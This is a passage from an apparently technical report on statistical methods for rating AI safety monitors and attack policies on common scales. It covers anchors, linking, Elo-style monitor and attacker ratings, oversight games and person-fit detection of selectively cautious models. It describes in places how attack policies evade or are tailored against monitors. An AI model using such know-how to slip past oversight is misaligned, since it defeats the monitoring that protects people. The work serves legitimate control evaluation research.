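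Anchor attacks and anchor monitors have different weaknesses, so using both provides a check. If the new study's monitors come out 0.9 logits ahead of the old study's using anchor attacks, but only 0.3 ahead using anchor monitors, one likely explanation is leaked transcripts. Another is that the anchor attacks are unusually easy for the newer monitors in particular.

### Finding an anchor that has drifted

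Suppose the two studies in the worked example also shared a fourth anchor, with a strength of 0.9 in study 1 and −2.0 in study 2. Its difference of 2.9 would raise the average shift from 0.9 to 1.4. To test whether this anchor has drifted, an evaluator can compare its difference with the average shift from the other three anchors, which it exceeds by 2.0 logits. If every strength estimate has an independent standard error of 0.3, this excess has a standard error of 0.49. The excess is therefore about four standard errors from zero, too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

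A test at the 5% level will flag about five of 100 sound anchors by chance. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) deals with this problem in benchmarks that exist in several languages. The analysis aligns each language's scale with the English one, using as anchors the quarter of questions whose rank varies least between languages. It then tests how far each of the other questions has moved.

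To limit false alarms, the analysis uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × rank / m, and flags that question and all those before it. On average, at most about 5% of the flagged questions should be false alarms.

These tests can only detect an anchor that has moved relative to the others. If every anchor has leaked and looks 1 logit weaker, the differences agree perfectly, and the data look just like those from a study with monitors that are 1 logit better. Detecting this would require anchors that can't have leaked, such as frozen monitors or transcripts an organisation has kept private.

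### Error along a chain of studies

If each study links only to the one before it, the errors accumulate. If the links are independent and each has a standard error of s, the standard error after k links is s × √k. For s = 0.2 logits, the standard error after nine links is 0.6 logits, or about 104 Elo points. This error is the same for every monitor in the last study, so testing more monitors on that study's own attacks doesn't reduce it.

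A bias that is always in the same direction grows faster. If leakage adds 0.1 logits at every link, monitors will appear to have improved by 0.9 logits after nine links even if they have not improved.

Exam boards limit both problems by linking each new exam to several old ones, which also helps them notice when one of the old exams gives an odd result. Moses reports that from 1994 to 2016, each new version of the SAT, an American college admissions test, linked back to four earlier versions. Even a large testing programme's scales can drift, as a 1975 study found the SAT's verbal and mathematics scales had over the previous decade.

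Evaluators can also link distant studies directly. If the tenth study reruns the first study's transcripts or its frozen monitors, a single link with a standard error of 0.2 replaces the chain of nine. This works only while those transcripts or monitors still produce both catches and misses.

### Fixed scales in AI evaluation

AI evaluators already use some of these methods. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the 2PL to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then held the questions' difficulties and discriminations fixed and used them to score models that were not included in the fit.

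Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints from the training of six models, using the score on one benchmark to predict the model's rank on another that measures the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for a rival method. In a separate comparison, a different rival that used 143 questions did almost as well as the new method (8.7 places versus 8.6). The method also picks questions to suit each model. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better predictions to the latent-trait model, and the less noisy scores to the choice of questions.

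Fixed parameters are useful only if they remain valid for later models. Li and colleagues checked this by leaving whole families of models out of the fit and by scoring newer models with parameters fitted to older ones. They report that the parameters carried over reasonably well. Their items were ordinary benchmark questions, so the result is only indirect evidence that attack strengths would carry over to new monitors.

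In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) use anchor models to keep their rating scale fixed across releases. They rate language models that play ten games against one another on Kaggle's Game Arena platform. Within a single release, they set the weakest model's rating to zero. Doing this in every release would change all the ratings whenever a weaker model joined, so across releases they hold the average rating of 15 unchanged models at 165.49 Elo points.

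Between the first release and November 2026, the number of rated models grew from 23 to 39. The 15 unchanged models kept nearly the same order, and none moved by more than one rank. But a change in a single anchor can still shift the scale when the anchors' average is fixed. If one of the 15 gained 30 points for an unrelated reason, every other model's rating would fall by 2.

Game Arena also shows how easily anchors can be lost. Eight of the original 23 models could not serve as anchors because the team had upgraded the software that runs them and so had to test them again as new entrants. In October 2026 the team stopped scheduling matches for six older models, so some of the newest models never played them. A monitor that depends on a company's hosted model could be lost as an anchor in the same way.

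### Measures of strength from outside the test results

Anchors require someone to rerun the same attacks or monitors. It would take less work to infer an attack's strength from something evaluators can observe without running any monitor.

The content of transcripts might help put attacks from different studies on one scale. Truong and colleagues trained a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text, using results from 172 language models on 22 datasets. The predictions worked about as well as difficulties estimated from test results, at much lower cost. An evaluator could train a similar predictor on attack transcripts of known strength. It would be least reliable for new attack policies unlike any in its training data, where evaluators would need it most.

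Rubrics are another option. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 of them, each rating one kind of demand that a question makes, such as logical reasoning, from 0 to "5 or above". Each level has three example questions. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions. The ratings depend on the wording of the rubrics and not on which systems took the test, so they avoid the problem that Zhou and colleagues see in latent-trait parameters.

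Rubrics depend on consistent raters, though. When 15 researchers rated the demands of the Game Arena games from 0 to 5, their agreement ranged from 0.34 for one game to 0.82 for others, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rubric levels also aren't measured in logits, so only results from real monitors can show how much harder a level 4 attack is to catch than a level 3 attack.

Red-team hours are easy to report but hard to interpret. Stanford AIMS Lab compares 50 people who each spend one hour on many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single kind. Both teams use 50 hours, but the first tries more kinds of attack and the second produces harder ones. Results also may not rise steadily with effort, since the red team behind policies A to D made little progress for several weeks. Measuring effort by computing power has the same drawback, because a red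 team can use the same amount on many weak attempts or a few strong ones.

The last candidate is the attacking model's general capability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that the log-odds of attack success tracked the capability gap between the two. Four older models did not fit the trend, so general capability is not the only influence, and a relationship found in chatbots may not hold for monitors.

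All four measures are proxies. To convert one into logits, an evaluator has to fit an equation such as:

b = c + d × proxy + error

Estimating c and d requires attacks whose strengths are already on a common scale, so a proxy can extend a linked scale but can't create one. The size of the error term shows how far to trust the proxy. Suppose the proxy predicts that a new policy has a strength of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.8, and a small test with an anchor monitor gives 2.0, with a standard error of 0.4. If the two errors are independent, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error gives 1.8, with a standard error of 0.36. The test gets 80% of the weight, and adding the proxy reduces the standard error only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.36.

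### What a study must publish

For every Game Arena release, Plomecka and colleagues fix and record the game definitions, model versions, prompts, scoring rules and other settings. For others to link to a monitor evaluation, its evaluators need to publish:

- each monitor's verdict on every attack transcript and every harmless one, with its suspicion score if it gives one, and labels for the policy, the task and repeated readings
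- the anchor transcripts and the date of their first release, or a way for others to test a monitor on them without seeing them
- the results of at least one open-weight monitor on every attack set
- each monitor's exact model version, prompt, software and flagging threshold
- the rules for counting repeated attempts, failures and refusals, and the judge that decided whether an attack reached its goal
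- the red team's hours and computing budget, and any monitor whose verdicts it used while developing the attacks
- the estimated skills and strengths with their standard errors, and the linking method

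## Ratings of monitors and attackers fitted so far

A language model can act as a monitor or an attacker, so progress in language models should strengthen both sides. If attackers gain more, the catch rate will fall when a developer upgrades the agent and the monitor together. To find out which side gains more, researchers have begun to rate each model both as a monitor and as an attacker, and to compare how the two ratings change with general capability.

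### Four oversight games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had about 15 language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini". The models played both roles, and the win rates over all pairings gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Engels and colleagues measured general capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The models, all now old, ranged from a small Llama model rated 1103 to a version of GPT-4o rated 1377.

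They expected a model's rating in a game, E, to depend on its general rating, g, in three stages:

E = E₁ if g is at most g₁

E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂

E = E₁ + α(g₂ − g₁) if g is at least g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play properly, and small gains in capability make no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general rating adds α points to its rating in the game. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows. Engels and colleagues call this shape a "double ReLU", after a function common in neural networks.

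All three stages appeared in a simple counting game, where the best models found the winning strategy and could not improve further. The oversight games did not always show every stage, so Engels and colleagues chose between a straight line and a line with a plateau for those games using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

| Game | The Guard's job | Guard rating as capability rises | Houdini rating as capability rises |
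|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret enemy | Rises faster | Rises |
| Debate | A judge decides which debater is right | Rises | Flat |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden fault in a program | Rises slightly | Rises faster |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to contain an AI in a role-played story | Rises | Mostly flat |

The Wargames result can be read in more than one way. An online summary of the work, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes both ratings as rising, with Houdini's rising more slowly and fitting its line less well. The Debate result held on three of four sets of questions. On the fourth, both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues consider Houdini's flat line in Debate unsurprising because the debaters argue against each other. The flat line is therefore weak evidence about monitoring, where nobody argues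 against the attacker.

Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to predict the success of a chain of oversight in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. For a final model 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated chance that every step succeeds ranged from 9.4% in Wargames to 51.7% in Debate. The tested models spanned only 274 points, so these estimates depend on extending the lines well beyond the data.

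### What the coding game measured

In Backdoor Code, the Guard's verdict matters only if automatic tests show that Houdini's attack works. Houdini lost if it failed to produce a working attack in five tries. Engels and colleagues found that more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their attacks worked. Among working attacks, those by more capable models were no more likely to get past the Guard.

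Houdini's rating therefore mixed two abilities that the two-step model separates: completing an attack and evading the monitor. Suppose one attacker completes 40% of its attacks and another completes 80%, and the monitor misses 30% of the completed attacks from each. The attackers win 12% and 24% of their games, a difference of 0.84 logits. The second attacker's rating will be 146 points higher, although its attacks are no harder to catch.

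Failed attacks also shrink the measured gap between Guards, just as they shrink the gap between monitors compared by stealth rate. The slight rise in the Guards' ratings may therefore understate how much better the more capable Guards were at recognising working attacks.

Engels and colleagues tested concealment against a single fixed Guard, which limits their finding. The more capable Houdinis also produced working attacks on more of the programs. If attacks on the additional programs were easier to spot, they could have masked an improvement in concealment. Comparing attackers only on programs where all of them succeeded would remove this difference.

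The stated conditions for a Houdini win don't involve any harmless programs either, so part of a Guard's rating may reflect its flagging threshold.

### A Bayesian model with task terms

A proposal from November 2025 would apply similar ratings to Control Arena, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of control evaluations. Its basic model has one term each for the attacker, the defender and the task:

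logit P(attack succeeds) = A − D + α

A is the attacker's ability, D is the defender's, and α is how much the task favours the attacker. This is a many-facet Rasch model written from the attacker's side. An attack succeeds if it reaches its harmful goal and the monitor's suspicion score stays below a threshold, so A combines skill at reaching the goal with skill at avoiding suspicion, as Houdini's rating did.

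Some settings in Control Arena contain thousands of similar tasks, while others contain only a few very different ones. The model therefore splits α into an average for each setting and a deviation for each task, with partial pooling across the tasks in a setting.

Testing every combination of attacker, defender and task would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The proposal is to start with enough tests to link all the attackers, defenders and tasks through shared comparisons, then spend the rest of the budget in rounds, each on the combinations where the fitted model's estimates are most uncertain. If the model is correct, choosing tests this way doesn't bias a Bayesian analysis, because the choice depends only on results that the analysis already includes.

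If the model is wrong, adaptive testing may not reveal it. Suppose one monitor is unusually poor against one attacker. An additive model fitted to plenty of data on both will predict the result of that pairing with little uncertainty, so adaptive testing is unlikely to select it. Evaluators could guard against this by choosing some of the pairings they test at random.

The proposal also includes a more flexible version, in which α depends on how capable the monitor and attacker are. Similarly, a chess position can favour one side when beginners play it and the other when experts do. This version needs more data, and the designer doubts that the first samples will be large enough.

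The task terms would have another use, which is to test whether models can tell which tasks favour an attacker. A model would compare pairs of tasks, and the evaluators would check its answers against the fitted values of α:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × |difference in α|))

A model that guesses has β = 0. A model with β = 1 would choose correctly 88% of the time when two tasks differ by 2 logits. Errors in the fitted task terms would lower β by making some correct answers look wrong. This matters most for tasks with few tests.

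The proposal's published results come from simulated data, so the trends they show for attackers and defenders are not evidence about real models. Its designer had begun to run the method on real evaluations. The designer also plans to have people play both roles, because a rating would mean more if readers could compare it with the performance of, say, a security researcher given a certain number of hours.

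### Six models in both roles on LinuxArena

An experiment in 2026 fitted ratings to real control evaluations on LinuxArena. Its full formula is:

logit(safety) = (monitor setup + its developer) − (attacker + its developer) + environment + rules

"Safety" is the number of flagged attacks divided by the total of flagged attacks and unflagged attacks that reached their goal. "Rules" means what the defenders may do, such as only reading transcripts or also confining the agent. The developers can be people or AI systems, and their terms represent how much they add to whatever they work on.

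The formula can separate these influences only if the design varies them independently. For example, estimating a developer's contribution requires several developers to work on the same models. If every monitor setup belongs to only one set of rules, the data cannot separate the term for those rules from the average quality of their setups, although the experimenters consider that term statistically determined. Separating the two requires a further assumption, such as that the average setup is equally good under each set of rules.

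The main experiment avoided most of these difficulties because it used one environment and one set of rules. Six language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5) each served as both monitor and attacker, giving 36 pairings. The test set had 60 attack runs and 60 harmless ones, and the experimenters set the false-positive rate at 5%.

Each of the 36 pairings ran twice. The first time, all monitors shared one simple prompt and all attackers shared another. The second time, an automated researcher built on Claude Code tuned both prompts for each pairing on separate training tasks.

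The definition of safety counts a failed attack as a catch if the monitor flagged it and leaves it out otherwise. This is the stricter of the two counting rules that Griffin and colleagues use, and it doesn't fully separate an attacker's ability to complete attacks from its ability to hide them. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of completed attacks and 75% of failed ones. If an attacker completes 80 of 100 attacks, the monitor misses 8 of those and flags 87 attacks in total, so safety is 87/95, or 91.6%. If a second attacker completes only 40 of 100, the monitor misses 4 of those and flags 81 in total, so safety is 81/85, or 95.3%. The second attacker's rating is 108 points lower, even though the monitor catches the same share of completed attacks from both.

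Refusals cause a similar problem. The experimenters warn that a strong model that often refuses to attack can look like a weak attacker, and they chose models that did not refuse too often. A refusal that the monitor doesn't flag is left out of the calculation, so it only makes the sample smaller. If a model starts an attack, gets flagged and then refuses to continue, it counts as caught, which lowers its attacker rating.

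The 5% false-positive rate also adds uncertainty, because it is based on only three flags in 60 harmless runs. For the invented monitor that catches 80% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, a true rate of 3% instead of 7% would change the rating by more than 100 points. The experimenters calculated intervals from the curvature of the likelihood and by refitting the model to 4,000 resampled sets of runs, and the two methods mostly agreed. But if both keep the flagging thresholds fixed, neither accounts for this uncertainty.

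### What the fit can and cannot confirm

The experimenters report that the ratings reproduce each monitor's overall safety against all attackers, and each attacker's overall result against all monitors. This happens by construction. Maximum likelihood chooses each monitor's rating so that:

Σ n × (observed safety − predicted safety) = 0

The sum runs over the attackers that the monitor faced, and n is the number of runs that count in each pairing. The same equation holds for each attacker. The totals therefore match even if the model is badly wrong, as in this invented example with 100 runs in each cell:

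| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Monitor's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1, observed | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Monitor 1, predicted | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Monitor 2, observed | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Monitor 2, predicted | 70 | 70 | 140 |

Every total is exactly right, and every individual prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

Only the individual pairings can test the model. The zero point is arbitrary, so the 12 ratings contain 11 free values, and the 36 pairings leave 25 degrees of freedom. For each pairing, an evaluator can square the difference between observed and predicted safety and divide the square by p(1 − p)/n, where p is the predicted safety and n is the number of runs, then add up the results for all pairings. If the model is correct and the runs are independent, the sum should be about 25 and will exceed 37.7 only 5% of the time.

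The experimenters published the differences between observed and predicted safety for all 36 pairings and suggest that large ones may point to interesting behaviour. But with 60 runs per pairing and a predicted safety of 80%, the observed figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so one gap of 10 points among 36 pairings would not be surprising. Questions chosen in advance are easier to answer. For example, an evaluator could test whether models do unusually badly against monitors built on the same model by pooling the six pairings of a model with itself, which would reduce the standard error to about 2 points.

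### Tuned prompts and the two trends

The version with tuned prompts has a weaker design than the one with simple prompts. A monitor consists of a model and its prompt, so tuning the prompts for each pairing produced 36 different monitors and 36 different attack policies, each of which met only one opponent. Linking all 72 through shared opponents would take at least 71 tests, but the experiment had 36. The fit contains no terms for the prompts, although the experimenters argue that the ratings are still valid because it controls for differences between them. The ratings describe how well each model does on average after the automated researcher has tuned both sides, and they don't account for any advantage from a particular pair of prompts.

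Such ratings are still useful if the tuning procedure and its budget were the same throughout. Evaluators could connect the design by saving one of the 36 attack sets and running the other 35 monitors on it.

The experimenters compared the two roles by subtracting each model's attacker rating from its monitor rating. They justify this by noting that a 400-point difference means ten times the odds in both roles. But the roles have no common zero point, so only the trend in the difference across models is meaningful.

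They then related this difference to the Epoch Capability Index, Epoch AI's measure of general capability. For each point on the index, the difference rose by 16 points with tuned prompts and fell by 14 with simple prompts. Epoch AI estimates that a gain of five index points roughly corresponds to a doubling of the length of tasks that models can complete. If the monitor and attacker both improved that much from a starting catch rate of 80%, the rate would rise to 86% under the tuned-prompt trend and fall to 73% under the simple-prompt trend.

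Neither trend is well established. The intervals around the ratings are wide, and the experimenters report a small R² for both trends, so capability accounts for little of the variation between models. With only six models, an ordinary regression would need an R² above about 0.66 to distinguish a trend from zero at the 5% level. The experimenters have low to medium confidence in these findings and think the prompts were probably not tuned enough.

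They suggest that monitors gained more in the tuned version because tuning made them robust to many attackers. The design can't confirm this, since no tuned monitor faced more than one attacker. Other possible explanations are that the automated researcher was better at improving monitor prompts than attack prompts, or that the change in the trend is due to chance.

A smaller test compared the automated researcher working alone and with human feedback. The only pairing was GPT-5 as the attacker and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor. Human feedback raised the monitor side's rating by 50 points, multiplying the odds of a catch by 1.33, and had little or no effect on the attacker side. If each of the four combinations had 60 independent attack runs, the standard error of the monitor's gain would be at least 45 points. The experimenters doubt that the gain is noise because they also saw it in the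 training runs, but the automated researcher used those runs to select the prompts.

### Which side gains more from general capability

Guards gained more than Houdinis in three of the four games, and Houdinis gained more in the fourth, Backdoor Code. On LinuxArena, which side gained more depended on the prompts, and neither trend was clear. The Bayesian proposal offers a way to estimate which side gains more but no evidence from real models. Together, these sources do not support a general claim that either monitors or attackers gain more.

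Backdoor Code and LinuxArena deserve the most weight because their tasks are closest to a monitor reading an agent's work. In both, the attacker ratings still depend partly on how often attacks reach their goal, which matters for forecasts because that rate cannot exceed 100%. If the monitor in the earlier example always misses 30% of completed attacks, raising completion from 40% to 80% doubles the attacker's win rate from 12% to 24%, but perfect completion would raise it only to 30%. The attacks that Griffin and colleagues tested already reached their goal about four times in five. A trend that comes mostly from completion would therefore soon level off, while one that comes from better concealment could continue.

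The slopes from the two experiments can't be averaged either, since a point on Chatbot Arena and a point on the Epoch Capability Index are different units. A better test would report completed and caught attacks separately, run the same monitor prompts against every attacker, and include many more than six models that vary widely in capability. The published LinuxArena data may already allow part of this, because an analyst who knows which attacks reached their goal can refit the simple-prompt ratings to those attacks alone.

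## When attack strength is not a single number

The LinuxArena ratings give each language model one number as a monitor and one as an attacker. If one number per role is enough, the gap in logits between any two monitors is the same on every attack. If policies and tasks also have separate strength terms, the policies rank in the same order on every task. Griffin and colleagues published results by task and for a second monitor, so anyone can check both predictions.

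### Two policies that swap places

The table shows how often the GPT-5.4 monitor missed successful attacks from two policies. Tasks X and Y stand for two of the harmful goals in the test, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 0.0% (0.0 to 0.0) | 33.3% (12.6 to 54.8) |
| Policy D | 74.1% (50.0 to 95.8) | 1.6% (0.0 to 7.9) |

Across all tasks, the two policies look about equally strong, with miss rates of 20.8% for C and 22.7% for D at the level of effort shown here. But D is far stronger on task X and C on task Y, and the intervals don't overlap on either task.

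On task Y, policy C is 3.4 logits stronger than policy D. If C had the same lead on task X, the monitor would have missed about 99% of C's attacks there. Even the interval endpoints most favorable to the single-number model imply a miss rate of about 63%, yet the monitor caught all 30 attacks. Because there were no misses, the bootstrap interval has zero width and understates the uncertainty, but the rule of three still puts the miss rate below about 10%.

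Adding a separate term for each task doesn't help. The monitor also caught every successful attack from policies A and B on task X, so X looks easy for the monitor against three policies and very hard against the fourth.

Policy D had only 18 transcripts on task X and 21 on task Y, all from its preselected set. The percentages are consistent with three monitor readings per transcript, in which case the 1.6% is one miss in 63 readings. Still, a few more misses on task Y would not restore the order.

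These results rule out a model with one strength per policy plus one difficulty per task. A model with a separate strength for every combination of policy and task remains possible, because it can fit any results from a single monitor. Testing whether each monitor has a single skill therefore requires results from at least two monitors.

### Two monitors whose gap changes

Griffin and colleagues also ran a monitor with the same prompt but a different language model, Qwen 3.8 27B. In the table, setting 1 is the cloud infrastructure environment, setting 2 is LinuxArena, and the gap is the GPT-5.4 monitor's lead in logits.

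| | Setting 1: GPT-5.4 missed | Setting 1: Qwen missed | Gap | Setting 2: GPT-5.4 missed | Setting 2: Qwen missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 0.6 | 0.2% | 36.8% | 5.7 |
| Policy C | 20.8% | 20.4% | 0.0 | 0.2% | 30.3% | 5.4 |
| Policy D | 22.7% | 16.0% | −0.4 | 16.2% | 27.9% | 0.7 |

With policy B, the gap grows from 0.6 logits to 5.7. If it had stayed at 0.6, the GPT-5.4 monitor's miss rate in setting 2 would have been about 24% instead of 0.2%. The gap also differs between policies in setting 2, where it is large for B and C but small for D.

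A difference in flagging thresholds is the obvious suspect, but it can't produce this pattern. With thresholds in the model, the logit for catching an attack is θ − b − τ, so the gap between two monitors on the same attack is:

(θ₁ − τ₁) − (θ₂ − τ₂)

This doesn't depend on the attack, so it is the same in both settings. Explaining the results for policy B would require one monitor's threshold to move by about 5 logits relative to the other's between settings, in which case a single threshold per monitor would not be enough either.

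The two-parameter model could fit the change by making policy B's attacks about nine times as discriminating in setting 2. But with only two monitors, that would just restate the two gaps in other terms.

The figure of 5.7 is imprecise because it depends on very few misses, perhaps one. If the GPT-5.4 monitor's miss rate were 1.1%, the upper end of its interval, the gap would still be 4.0 logits. If all four miss rates for policy B were at the ends of their intervals most favourable to a constant gap, the gaps would be 2.0 and 3.6 logits.

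The red team developed policy B mainly with feedback from the Qwen monitor, which may make that monitor look worse than it is. But if this tailoring helped the attacks equally in both settings, its effect would cancel when the settings are compared, just as a threshold does. To explain the result, tailoring would have to help much more in setting 2, and the red team tuned policy B in setting 1. The difference is in the same direction for policy A, which the red team did not develop against either monitor. The Qwen monitor missed none of policy A's successful attacks in setting 1 and 8.3% in setting 2, while the GPT-5.4 monitor missed 0.2% in setting 1 and none in setting 2.

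### Residuals and differential functioning

Most failures are less obvious than these, so evaluators need ways to search for them. The simplest way is to check the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted catch rates. Suppose the model predicts that a monitor will catch 80% of a policy's attacks, but the monitor catches only 65 out of 100. The residual is −15 percentage points, or almost four standard errors. In a study with 36 pairings, like the one on LinuxArena, a cut-off of 3.2 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%.

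Residuals can also be correlated. If two attacks share something that the statistical model leaves out, monitors that do unexpectedly well on one will tend to do so on the other. Yen's Q₃ measures this correlation for a pair of items, and researchers often treat values above 0.2 as a warning. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applied it to refusals of harmful requests in 18 categories. The average was 0.027 for pairs of items in the same category and 0.004 for pairs in different ones, which supports a single dimension. However, the language models agreed only moderately on which categories were hardest (0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1). With a single dimension, every language model would rank the categories in the same order apart from noise, so this leaves some room for doubt.

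Differential functioning is the name for an item that is harder for one group than its overall ability predicts. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, describes the usual tests, and points out that a positive result is necessary but not sufficient for calling an item biased. The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability. Within each band it counts the right and wrong answers of group 1 (r₁ and w₁) and group 2 (r₂ and w₂), with n answers in total, and then combines the bands into one odds ratio:

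Σ (r₁ × w₂ / n) / Σ (w₁ × r₂ / n)

A ratio near 1 means that equally able members of both groups do equally well on the item. Logistic regression makes the same comparison but treats ability as a continuous variable.

Shifts in item difficulty can be large. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compared benchmark questions in other languages with their English versions. On MGSM, a set of maths word problems, 48.3% of the tested questions functioned differently, and the average shift in difficulty over all tested questions was 1.14 logits. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 logits. The questions are translations of one another, so even items meant to be the same can differ in difficulty.

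A study with only two monitors can compare them separately on each policy, although it has no groups of monitors to match. Suppose that among policy 1's attacks, monitor 1 alone caught 30 and monitor 2 alone caught 10. The estimated skill difference is ln(30/10), or 1.10 logits. Among policy 2's attacks, monitor 1 alone caught 10 and monitor 2 alone caught 20, so the estimate is ln(10/20), or −0.69 logits. The two estimates differ by 1.79 logits, with a standard error of 0.53, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance.

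Such a result doesn't reveal the cause. Stanford AIMS Lab treats a judge whose error rates differ between systems as a case of differential functioning. If the judge wrongly counts many of one policy's failed attacks as successes, monitors that sensibly pass those transcripts will seem weak against that policy.

### Person-fit statistics

Person-fit statistics ask whether one test-taker's pattern of answers is plausible. The log-likelihood of a monitor's verdicts is:

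l = Σ [x × ln p + (1 − x) × ln(1 − p)]

Here x is 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, and p is the predicted probability of a catch. The statistic l_z is l minus its expected value, divided by the standard deviation of l. It is strongly negative for unlikely patterns.

In the earlier table of three attacks, monitor 1 had catch probabilities of 88.1%, 50% and 11.9%. If it catches only the weak attack, l_z is 0.5. If it catches only the strong one, l_z is −3.8. The Rasch model gives it the same skill estimate in both cases. A real test would need far more than three attacks, but the calculation would be the same.

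Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested how well this works on chatbots in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some, and flagged any run with an l_z below the 10th percentile of ordinary models. This caught 90% of the runs in which models were cautious only in their weakest category, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase set off the caution. It caught only 35% of the runs in which models were cautious on every item, since a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. For the same reason, person-fit will often fail to flag a monitor that has changed its threshold for every transcript, but it should flag one that misses a particular kind of attack.

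### Three factors instead of one safety ability

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also asked whether safety is a single ability. They collected results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and fitted a 2PL to each benchmark, because they had rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discriminations on all eight. They then ran a factor analysis on the eight ability estimates of the 134 language models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

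No single safety ability could summarise the benchmarks. The three factors are labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01) and moderately related to contextual harm (0.65).

Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Refusal strictness therefore resembles a flagging threshold more than a skill. Evaluators can already measure a monitor's threshold with harmless transcripts, so some of the extra structure in these benchmarks may be of a kind they can already measure in monitors.

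Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard at least two factors as well established but say that they can't cleanly decide between two and three. They checked the number by fitting models with one to four factors directly to the items and predicting the answers of language models they had left out. The second factor improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, the third by 6,794 and the fourth by 2,286. The two-factor model scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

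A single benchmark can have the same problem. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HarmBench, which contains direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Using results from 81 language models on 398 items, they held out a fifth of the answers and tested how well different statistical models predicted them. They measured this by log-loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual answer), so lower is better. The best one-dimensional model scored 0.322, and a model with one dimension per type of request scored 0.258, which is roughly equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual answer from 72% to 77%.

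Copyright explains part of this, because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two dimensions still beat one on all five random splits, but only by 0.278 to 0.293.

Stewart and colleagues also tested for differential functioning between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 items when they matched models on overall refusal ability, but only one when they matched within each type of request. The number probably fell because the overall score mixed abilities in which the developers' models differ. They caution that the narrower matching uses the same items it tests and could hide real differences between developers, and the groups are small. An evaluator who finds that an attack functions differently for one family of monitors should still check first whether the attack set mixes several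 types of attack.

### Cycles

A single scale also can't represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, each option wins half its matches against the other two. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that Elo therefore gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each match, even though every result is certain.

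Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities only if the log-odds around every loop of three players add up to zero:

ln(p_AB / p_BA) + ln(p_BC / p_CB) + ln(p_CA / p_AC) = 0

If each player has a single rating, the three terms are r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A, which sum to zero. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the terms sum to 2.54.

Balduzzi and colleagues extend Elo by giving each player a position (u, v) on a plane as well as a rating:

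logit P(i beats j) = r_i − r_j + u_i × v_j − v_i × u_j

The extra part changes sign when i and j swap places, so the two players' chances of winning still add to 100%. Three players with equal ratings, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1.6, form a cycle in which each beats the next with 90% probability. More pairs of coordinates allow more complicated cycles.

They tried this on eight Go programs, among them two versions of AlphaGo (V and P here) and a rival called Zen:

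| | Observed | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| V beats P | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| P beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats V | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while the extended version picks the right one in all three. Some of that improvement comes from flexibility alone, because the extended model uses up to 24 numbers to fit at most 28 pairings among eight programs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that someone can manipulate these ratings by adding copies of a player. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar split into ranking and cycle to model which chatbot answers people prefer.

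Monitors never play each other, so the equivalent of a cycle is a loop through two monitors and two attacks. Balduzzi and colleagues show that skill minus difficulty explains a table of agents and tasks only if the terms around such loops cancel too. For logits, that means the gap between two monitors must be the same on both attacks. If we treat Policy B's two settings as the two attacks, the gap differs by 5.1 logits between them.

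Cycles between monitors can still appear when an evaluator counts wins by type of attack. Here are three invented monitors:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
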